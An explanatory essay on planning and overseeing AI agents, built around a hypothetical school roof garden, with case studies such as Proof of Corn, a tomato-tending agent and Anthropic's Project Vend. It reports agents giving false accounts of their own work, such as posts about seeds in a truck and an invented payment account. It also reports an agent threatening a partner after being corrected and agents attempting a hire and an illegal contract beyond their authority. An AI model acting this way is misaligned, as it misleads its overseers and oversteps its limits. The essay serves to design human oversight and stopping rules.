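|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The model's ideas also ended with lower scores on all of them, but with only 43 ideas, that difference could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the model's ideas, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

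Si and colleagues read the reviews to find out what had changed. Before the ideas were carried out, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards, they looked at whether it had beaten simpler methods, what resources it needed and whether the tests were fair. Some of the model's ideas had also called for work that wasn't feasible. One reviewer was excited by a proposal to have native speakers of several languages rate the results, but the researcher who carried it out used automatic scoring instead. Six of the model's ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, although the overall result stayed the same when Si and colleagues excluded them. A greenhouse plan could likewise impress the manager by relying on a full-time gardener, even if there isn't one.

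The drop of almost two points in effectiveness suggests that the first reviewers shared an error, because random errors from careless individual scoring would mostly cancel in an average over 24 ideas and several reviewers. More reviewers of the same kind would probably have made the same error.

The ideas were all ways of prompting language models that people could test on a computer within three months. The model that produced them dates from 2024. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the range of ideas that models produce with the range in published papers, but does not show whether ideas from newer models hold up better when someone carries them out.

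### Whether checking is easier than making

Many proposals for controlling capable AI systems depend on people being able to check work they could not have done themselves. This is possible for a sudoku, and for plans in a formal language, which a program can check one step at a time. If it were also possible for farm plans, the manager could safely use a model's greenhouse designs, even if they required far more expertise than the manager has.

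Leike and colleagues relied on a version of this claim when they proposed training agents on human feedback, but their version was about judging outcomes. The manager can weigh 20 kg of salad without knowing how to grow it. Before the harvest, the manager can judge the plan only by predicting what will happen on the roof. Si and colleagues' study shows how long a real test can take. A model can write a research idea in minutes, but a trained researcher needed over 100 hours to find out whether one was any good.

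A manager can reject a plan without testing all of it, because one fatal fault is enough. For example, an engineer can compare the weight of wet soil with the strength of the roof in an afternoon, and the manager can reject the design if the roof is too weak. To accept a plan, however, the manager needs to know that it has no fatal faults, including faults nobody thought to look for. Checking is easier than making for the parts of a plan that have a quick test, but a fatal fault may be in the other parts.

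#### Nine wrong plans

People can also be poor judges of their own plans. The organiser of a planning workshop asked three junior researchers to play *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players normally learn the rules by moving things around. The researchers had to write a complete plan first and give the odds that it would work.

All three studied their level and decided that it was impossible unless some doubtful guess about the rules was true, which they put at about 70% likely. When their plans failed, they made new guesses and gave them similar odds. After three rounds each, all nine plans had failed. If the 70% estimates had been right, nine failures in a row would happen less than once in 30,000 tries.

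They reasonably assumed that a puzzle has a solution, so if no solution exists without a certain rule, the rule must be true. But they wrongly believed they had ruled out every other solution. The same reasoning is worse for a real project, because the project may have no solution. A manager who thinks "the roof must be able to carry the beds, or we can't have a garden" still has no evidence that the roof can carry them, and so has reason to call the engineer.

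We can't tell how common the error is from three people and a game designed to be deceptive. A later group with more experienced members did better. One of them got the plan right the first time, and another failed but had given suitably low odds of success.

### Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban

Sri Lanka's 2021 national farming plan, drawn up without a language model, shows how a plan with attractive aims can fail because of a missing quantity. According to *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* (Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues, 2025), the government wanted to protect health and the environment, and Sri Lanka became the first country to attempt a full switch to organic farming. The government stopped imports of chemical fertiliser in May.

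Many Sri Lankan farmers had reason to find organic farming plausible. Land and Climate Review's *Why was organic policy blamed for Sri Lanka's financial crisis?* describes a 2018 survey in which 74% of farmers said they knew the methods well or very well. Farmers strongly agreed that organic farming was good for soils and health but were unsure about profits.

The ban removed one source of plant nutrients, and the country had little to replace it with. The economists Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, summarising their research for VoxDev, write that Sri Lanka had imported more than 95% of its fertiliser. Imports fell by over 99% within four months, and organic products never made up more than 4% of the total. The economists estimate from satellite images and weather records that rice yields fell by 32%, while the area planted stayed the same. Exports of crops that depend heavily on fertiliser fell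 by 33%.

The government lifted the ban in November 2021, amid protests. Sri Lanka normally grows nearly all its own rice, but Global Press Journal reports that the country imported 147,091 tonnes that year, up from 15,770 in 2020. Over 90% of that came in the last two months of 2021.

Drechsel and colleagues later made the missing calculation, comparing the nutrients that rice and the main plantation crops need with the organic material the country had or could have produced. There was not enough in any of their scenarios. Even a gradual change would have forced the government to import organic fertiliser, at a higher cost in foreign currency than chemical fertiliser. A single farm can go organic by buying manure from its neighbours, but this doesn't work when every farm switches at once, because the neighbours then need their own manure.

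#### How much the ban explains

Sri Lanka also went through a severe economic crisis, so writers disagree about how much harm to blame on the ban. The currency lost much of its value, the government defaulted on its debt in May 2022, and fuel ran short. Food prices in August 2022 were about 94% higher than a year earlier, according to GKToday's *FAO/WFP Crop and Food Security Assessment Mission (CFSAM) report*, which summarizes findings by two UN agencies. One of them, the World Food Programme (WFP), attributes the rise to the wider crisis.

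The poor harvest of 2022 also had more than one cause. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, forecast that the rice harvest would be 3 million tonnes, the smallest since a drought in 2017, mostly because farmers had used less fertiliser. FSIN (2023), a network that monitors food crises, attributes the shortage of farm chemicals first to the ban and then, after the ban ended, to the country's inability to pay for imports.

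The evidence is strongest for the first effect. Imports collapsed when the ban began, before the default, and yields then fell while farmers were planting as much land as before. The ban probably also made the financial crisis worse, because the country was short of foreign currency and had to spend some of it on rice. But the ban didn't account for the whole rise in prices, and it would be wrong to blame it for causing the crisis, which *Land and Climate Review* also disputes.

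Dullewe (2024), in *Impact of fertiliser ban*, reported that rice yields had still not fully recovered three years after the ban was lifted. In a survey soon after the ban, only 1% of farmers wanted to farm entirely without chemicals. A later government with a better plan for organic farming would first have to regain their support.

### Finding the fault before the harvest

#### Independent critics

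The manager could ask someone else to read the plan. In the calculation above, one reader picked a plan worth 1.09 on average from a set of ten. If two readers average their scores and make independent errors, the figure rises to 1.26. If their errors correlate at 0.8, as those of two similar models might, it rises only to 1.12. A second copy of the model is therefore a poor critic. An electrician, a plumber and someone who has kept a roof garden would make different mistakes from one another and from the model.

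What the manager asks the critic to do also matters. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems and asked them to decide which were wrong. Half of the answers were wrong, and the participants mostly could not solve the problems themselves. The figures for wrong answers below are derived from the published accuracy rates.

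| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that it was right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's own working | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that working | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

One-sided arguments made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Arguments on both sides lowered acceptance of wrong answers the most, and people still accepted more of the right ones than they did with no explanation. A summary of the model's working changed little. Each group had only 25 people and made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference between 58% and 47% could be chance. Still, asking for the best case against a plan takes almost no effort. The manager should ask a critic who did not write the plan and hasn't heard which design the manager prefers.

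#### Forecasts with stated odds

If the model says only that a plan "should work", the manager can't measure how wrong that prediction is. The manager can instead ask for the probability that each step will succeed, and multiply the probabilities. If each of the seven steps in the roof plan has a 90% chance of success, and the steps are independent, the whole plan has a 48% chance. Many readers would call that plan sound because each step is sound on its own.

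The puzzle exercise shows the weakness of this remedy, since the players stated their odds and were still badly wrong. But stating the odds exposed the error. After two failures at 70%, a player has good reason to distrust their next 70% estimate. Stated odds therefore help most when someone makes many forecasts and compares them with the results, as a supplier that has fitted hundreds of pumps can do. For a school's first garden, they mainly help the manager find the step the model is least sure of and check it first.

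#### A model of the system

A *model of the system*, meaning a set of calculations about water, nutrients, money or labour, tests whether the quantities in a plan are possible together. This check would have been the most useful one in Sri Lanka, where the question was how much fertiliser the country needed and how much it could make. For the roof, suppose each square metre of lettuce loses 5 litres of water a day in a heatwave. Before buying any pumps, anyone could calculate that 40 square metres would need 1,400 litres a week, more than twice the school's limit of 600.

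Budget calculations catch omissions that a reader of prose will miss, because an empty row is easier to notice than a missing sentence. But they depend on the figures used, and they can't predict whether volunteers will keep coming.

#### Small trials

A trial replaces a judgement about the plan with a measurement of what happens. If the measurement's error has a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, a result of 2 corresponds to a true value of about 1.8 on average instead of 1. By planting one bed in spring, the manager could learn whether the yield figure is right for this roof, whether the volunteers turn up, and how much of the salad goes uneaten. The trial might cost a few hundred dollars and take one term, and if it failed, the school would still have most of its grant. Of the four remedies, a trial is the best for faults that nobody predicted.

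A small trial is poor at revealing faults that appear only at full size. A single organic rice field in Sri Lanka could have thrived on manure from the next village without showing whether the country had enough for all its farms. Likewise, one bed on the school roof will do well on the kitchen's scraps, so the manager should also work out how much compost all 40 square metres would need.

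## Carrying out the plan and correcting it

Even a good plan for the school roof will need changes once people start building, and they need *feedback* to know what to change. Feedback is information about the results of past actions that reaches a person or program able to change the next actions, so a water meter that nobody reads provides none.

### How errors build up

Suppose the full greenhouse plan has 20 steps. Each has a 95% chance of going right, and the steps are independent, so an error in one does not change the chances of another. If one unrepaired error is enough to ruin the project, the chance of success is

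0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Now suppose that somebody catches and repairs half of the errors in time. Each step then has a 97.5% chance of ending well, and the chance of success rises to

0.975²⁰ ≈ 60%

Catching nine in ten errors would raise the success rate to 90%. A model that made half as many errors would also reach 60% with nobody checking its work, so checking can make up for a fairly large difference in skill.

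The steps of a real project are not independent, because one mistake can affect several of them. If the model thinks the roof gets sun all day when the building next door shades it until noon, it will choose the wrong crops, the wrong number of beds and the wrong harvest date. When errors cluster like this, the chance of a project with no errors rises above the 36% expected if errors were independent. In the extreme case, where the 20 steps either all go right or all go wrong, 95% of projects succeed, but repairing one step can't save the other 5%.

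An unnoticed error can also spread. A pump of the wrong size leads to pipes and then fittings of the wrong size. This lowers the 60%, because a repair that requires only a new pump in March may require a new pump, new pipes and a week of a plumber's time in May. The 36% doesn't change, because in that case the first error has already ruined the project.

Many steps also allow a second try. If the first sowing fails, the volunteers can sow again, and a step that works 95% of the time works 99.75% of the time with one retry. Suppose ten of the 20 steps allow a retry and ten, such as strengthening the roof, do not. The chance of success is then about 58%. It would rise only to 60% if the ten repeatable steps never failed, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from the other ten.

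Late feedback can make an agent overcorrect. Suppose an agent checks the soil every 30 minutes and adds 200 ml of water whenever the probe reads dry, but water takes 90 minutes to soak down to the probe. The agent will pour three times before the first 200 ml shows up in the readings. It needs a rule to wait after watering, or a daily limit on how much water it adds.

### Proof of Corn

In January 2026 the entrepreneur Seth Goldstein set out to disprove a remark by the investor Fred Wilson that AI can write code but can't affect the physical world. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to create an agent called Farmer Fred. *Can AI Grow Corn?* (Xu, 2026) describes the agent's goal as selling sweet corn at the Union Square Greenmarket in New York by 2 August. The agent had no machinery, so it had to arrange for farmers, truckers and market staff to do the work.

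By spring the agent had emailed landowners, farmers and research institutes, run more than a hundred routine checks, and spent $12.99 on a web address. Talks with five farm businesses in Iowa had not yet led to anything when Xu asked. In the end Dan Nelson, an Iowa farmer whose uncle had joined the project, planted the corn on 22 May.

#### Forty-one decisions and no action

The agent's public log, Farmer Fred (2026), has 50 entries for 4 to 16 June. About every six hours, a program checked whether anything had changed and, if so, called Claude and recorded the decision. Of the entries, 41 are completed checks, three are checks the program skipped because nothing had changed, and six are automated posts on social media.

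In all 41 of those checks, the decision concerned an email from Nelson reporting that planting was complete and asking about the monitoring equipment. The agent called the matter urgent, critical and a coordination failure. It usually listed three or four actions, but all 41 entries end with "Executed: none".

Meanwhile, all six automated posts treated planting as still to come. On 12 June, one check recorded that the corn had been in the ground for three weeks. About ten seconds later, a public post described the soil as still too cold and included the line "Seeds are sitting in my truck, waiting", although the agent has no truck.

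#### The model or the software

Much of this looks like a fault in the software around the model. Only six of the 41 decisions carried a note that they needed human approval, so waiting for permission cannot explain the other 35. In three entries, the decision begins with stray asterisks and has no reasons or actions, which suggests the program failed to read the model's formatting. The posts may contradict the checks because the part of the software that writes posts never received the planting date.

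The model also made mistakes. In four successive checks on 12 June, it reported that the issue had gone unresolved for more than five, six, seven and then eight days, as though each six-hour gap between checks were a day. It also invented morning walks around the plot, which the lack of a planting date did not require. It did notice that something was wrong, writing on 13 June that its repeated decisions were not resolving the issue. On other days it proposed taking the problem to a "governance council", but that led to no action either.

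The log doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the model and how much to the program. Nelson could have been left waiting because the model had no working way to send a reply, or because it had a working email tool and didn't use it. The agent exchanged emails with Xu, so it could send messages by some route, but that route may not have been available during the routine checks. Finding out would require comparing the program's code with the model's full output. The log also quotes only one subject line, so Nelson may have written once and the program may have presented the same email as new each time.

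#### Who was in charge

The project's website claimed that the agent was fully autonomous. But in its emails to Xu, the agent named Goldstein and the two Nelsons as the real authorities, and every message also went to Goldstein and Joseph Nelson, the farmer's uncle. One possible adviser refused to take soil advice from a computer, so Goldstein spent an hour on the phone repeating what the agent had already written.

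A human farm manager also works through other people, so this alone does not make the experiment worthless. But nobody clearly held the manager's job. The agent could not be relied on to act, and Goldstein told Xu that he had put off introducing it to Dan Nelson out of "pure laziness". The introduction was still on the agent's task list on 11 June, almost three weeks after Nelson had planted the corn. Any of the three men could have noticed the entries about the equipment and made a phone call.

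It is unclear whether anyone harvested or sold the corn. Xu wrote in spring, and in June the agent still planned to harvest on 8 August, six days after the corn was supposed to be on sale in New York. A good harvest would be weak evidence of the agent's ability, because Dan Nelson already knows how to grow corn.

### The tomato plant

Martin DeVido, a developer in Boise, Idaho, gave Claude a much smaller job and connected it to the equipment around a single tomato plant named Sol. According to dri.es' *Claude is growing a tomato plant*, the model ran about every 30 minutes. It read the temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and soil moisture, looked at the plant through a camera, and decided whether to switch on the lamp, heat mat, fan or water pump. In one check it compared readings from two moisture probes and gave the plant 200 ml of water.

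Claude handled the daily care, but DeVido first spent several months building the system, and he plants the seedlings himself, as he told Semafor in May 2026.

At one point, an equipment failure stopped the lights, heating and airflow. HortiDaily's *Experiment tests using AI to grow tomatoes without human involvement* reports that the system detected the problem, assessed the risks and got the equipment working again before the plant was damaged. MDZ's *La inteligencia artificial que cultiva tomates* gives a more dramatic account, in which the plant began to wilt within hours and Claude restored everything within minutes at three in the morning. HortiDaily lists MDZ among its sources, so the two reports are not independent. MDZ also describes the project as Anthropic's and as free of errors. It does not explain what broke or how it was repaired, which matters because restarting a frozen program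 would be much easier for an agent than replacing a burnt-out fan.

After more than 100 days the plant was still growing. The accounts don't include a weight for any tomatoes, or the cost of the electricity or of running the model thousands of times. DeVido also funds the project with money from a joke cryptocurrency that the plant's fans created, so his funding depends partly on keeping the public interested.

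The missing comparison with simple controls matters more than the missing yield figure. A thermostat, a lamp timer and a cheap moisture switch can also keep a tomato plant alive. The model should be most useful when something happens that these devices can't handle, such as a broken heater or spots on the leaves. The equipment failure is the only reported example of this, and a fair test would expose the model and the simple controls to the same set of faults.

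### A shop that had to make a profit

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, ran a longer experiment that involved other people. They put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. In the instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, they told the model that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make profits by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

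The agent, which the staff called Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on the office's messaging system. It could also email Andon Labs, whose employees restocked the shelves and posed as the wholesaler.

#### Why it lost money

The goal was clear and the agent still lost money. Anthropic describes several causes.

- It set prices without research. When employees became keen on tungsten cubes, the agent bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.
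- It let customers talk it into discounts, and gave away some items, including a cube, for nothing.
- It ignored good offers. One customer would have paid $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent replied only that it would bear the request in mind.
- It invented facts. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

Feedback reached the agent quickly and in plain words, but often had no lasting effect. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but was offering them again within days. In the calculation at the start of this section, that error would count as caught but not repaired.

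On 31 March 2025, the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal by inventing a meeting in which security had explained the whole thing as an April Fool's joke, not by accepting the correction. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

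#### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Weekly losses became rare, and the shop expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic credits much of the improvement to better tools and stricter procedures. The agent could always see what each item had cost, keep records of its customers and collect payment before ordering. When someone asked for a new product, it had to research the price and delivery time before quoting either. Prices rose and waits got longer, but both were more realistic. The agent could not pay for goods itself, so a person checked every purchase.

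Adding a supervisor worked less well. Anthropic made a second agent, Seymour Cash, the chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of Cash. Cash ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. An agent that made custom clothing and other branded goods did better, partly because its job was separate from the shopkeeper's.

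The shopkeeper and its chief executive were both ready to agree to a fixed price for a large quantity of onions to be delivered months later. An employee stopped them by pointing out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. After a report of theft, the shopkeeper tried to hire a guard at $10 an hour. The wage was below California's minimum, and the shopkeeper had no authority to make the hire.

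It is unclear from the second phase which change helped most, because the models, tools, instructions and colleagues all changed, and these changes often overlapped. Anthropic's staff had also grown tired of pestering the agent for deals, so easier customers may explain part of the improvement. To separate these causes, someone would have to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools, on the same requests.

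#### A café and a store

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. Fortune (2026) describes a café and a San Francisco store, Andon Market, each run by a lead agent that oversees other agents for purchasing, customers and deliveries. The café's lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made job offers. The store's agent hired two full-time workers.

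Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs says these businesses have no human decision-makers. People still do the physical work, and the store's workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. That protects them if the agent runs out of money or forgets them, but a human company also bears the consequences of the agent's worst mistakes. The hiring shows that an agent can complete a long chain of steps involving strangers, which Farmer Fred never clearly did. It doesn't show that either business can cover its costs.

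### Comparing the cases

The table sets the three main cases beside the plan for the school roof.

| | Proof of Corn | Tomato plant | Project Vend | School roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Sell corn at a named market by a set date | Keep one plant healthy | Make a profit and avoid bankruptcy | 20 kg of salad a week, within limits on money and water |
| Time until results show | 11 weeks from planting to planned harvest | Hours for moisture, months for fruit | Days for a sale, weeks for profit | Hours for water, weeks for lettuce, a term for what pupils eat |
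| Work that people did | Field work, and most real decisions | Building the system and planting | Restocking, deliveries and rescues | Building, sowing, cleaning and serving |
| Cost of a serious error | A season's crop | One plant | Stock and some money | Sick pupils or a damaged roof |

Farmer Fred had a clear goal that included a product, a place and a date, but its log shows the agent stuck on one email. The agent tending the tomato plant had the vaguest goal and the best reported result. It also had quick readings, a handful of switches and nobody to persuade. Any of these differences could explain the result, and so could the skill and attention of the people who built each system.

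Three cases without controls aren't enough to estimate a failure rate. A system that kept only one plant in ten alive would still succeed on a single attempt 10% of the time, and people are more likely to write about the plant that lived. The failures are more useful than the success because they show what went wrong in enough detail for others to look for the same fault. For example, a school could check in an afternoon whether its own agent's decisions lead to actions.

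The school roof combines the hard parts of all three cases. It depends on volunteers, as the corn depended on a farmer, and its pumps, like the tomato plant's, need attention within hours. It also has customers who can ask for things. One risk is greater than in any of the other cases, because 200 children will eat the produce. Tending a tomato plant well for a year would be very little evidence that an agent could manage the school roof.

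### Running the school roof in stages

#### A pilot with the numbers chosen first

The school could begin with a single pilot bed of 4 square metres. At the specification's assumed yield of 0.5 kg per square metre a week, the bed should produce 2 kg a week. The roof has 60 square metres of usable space, so reaching 20 kg a week takes at least a third of a kilogram per square metre, or about 1.3 kg from the pilot bed. The bed's weekly yield could therefore be 2 kg or more, between 1.3 kg and 2 kg, or less than 1.3 kg.

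| Average weekly harvest from the pilot bed | What it means for the roof | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg or more | 40 m² of beds are enough | Build the rest in stages |
| 1.3 kg to 2 kg | The target needs 40 to 60 m² | Work out the cost and water again first |
| Less than 1.3 kg | The whole roof could not reach the target | Stop, or change the crop or the target |

The manager should write this table before sowing anything, because after a term of work the volunteers will see the 1.2 kg they grew as a promising start, and a model trained to please may well agree.

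The pilot also has to run long enough to give a reliable average. If weekly harvests typically vary by 0.6 kg either side of the average, one week's harvest is weak evidence. Over eight weeks, the measured average would typically be off by about 0.2 kg, provided that each week's harvest varies independently of the others. A long heatwave would break that condition, so the volunteers should also record the weather. They should treat an average of 1.9 kg as too close to the threshold to be conclusive.

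The pilot bed needs a separate limit on water. If the school's 600 litres a week are spread over 40 square metres, the bed can use 60 litres a week. If a low yield means that the roof needs all 60 square metres, the bed's allowance drops to 40 litres. A bed could therefore pass both tests separately even though its results, taken together, show that the full design won't work.

Someone should also count how often a person has to rescue the agent and how many hours the volunteers give. Otherwise a pilot could succeed because a retired gardener fixed everything unnoticed, and the full-size project could then fail when the gardener could not keep up. The figures should come from the kitchen scales, the water meter and the bank statement. The agent can add them up but should not supply them, because agents sometimes report things that are false. Claudius invented a payment account, and Farmer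 Fred's posts described seeds in a truck three weeks after planting.

#### When to stop

*Stopping conditions* are results that people agree in advance will halt the work. For an agent on the roof, they might be

- a laboratory result outside the legal limits
- water use at twice the expected rate for a day
- two probes in the same bed that disagree by more than a set amount
- spending that passes $500 in a week without approval
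- the same decision at four checks in a row with no action taken.

The last of these would have exposed Farmer Fred's problem within a day if it had been checked every six hours. The rule takes one line of code to write, but its alarm has to go to somebody's phone, because an alarm that only added a line to the log would have been as useless as the agent's plan to escalate.

The agent also needs a safe way to stop, because a crop grown in moving water can die within hours if everything is switched off. When it halts, it should keep the pumps running at a fixed setting, freeze all orders, keep the salad out of the kitchen and call a person. The volunteers should test this once during the pilot by unplugging a probe and seeing what the agent does.

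Some conditions should end the project, not just pause it. The manager might decide in advance that the school will buy salad instead if it has spent $3,000 and the pilot bed hasn't met its target in two terms. By then the money spent will feel like a reason to continue, although no decision can bring it back.

#### Which steps need a person

If the agent had to ask before every 200 ml of water, the manager would soon approve requests without reading them. Approval helps most at steps that nobody can undo. In the example where ten of the 20 steps are like this, a person who caught half of the errors at those ten would raise the project's chance of success from 58% to about 76%. The same checking at the repeatable steps could not raise it above 60%.

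On the roof, the irreversible steps include loading the structure, signing a contract, paying for custom-made beds, putting live fish in a tank, and serving the first harvest. The agent's request for approval should state what it will do, what that costs, what can't be undone, and which measurement supports it. Some of these steps need approval from someone other than the manager. An engineer should approve the load, and someone who knows food safety should approve the first harvest. A person who knew of an unusual law stopped the onion contract after two agents had let it through.

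Each request also needs a deadline and a rule for what the agent should do if nobody answers, or the work will stall as it did in Iowa. An order for new beds can wait until Monday, but a failed pump can't, so the agent should have standing permission to switch to the spare one and tell the caretaker afterwards.
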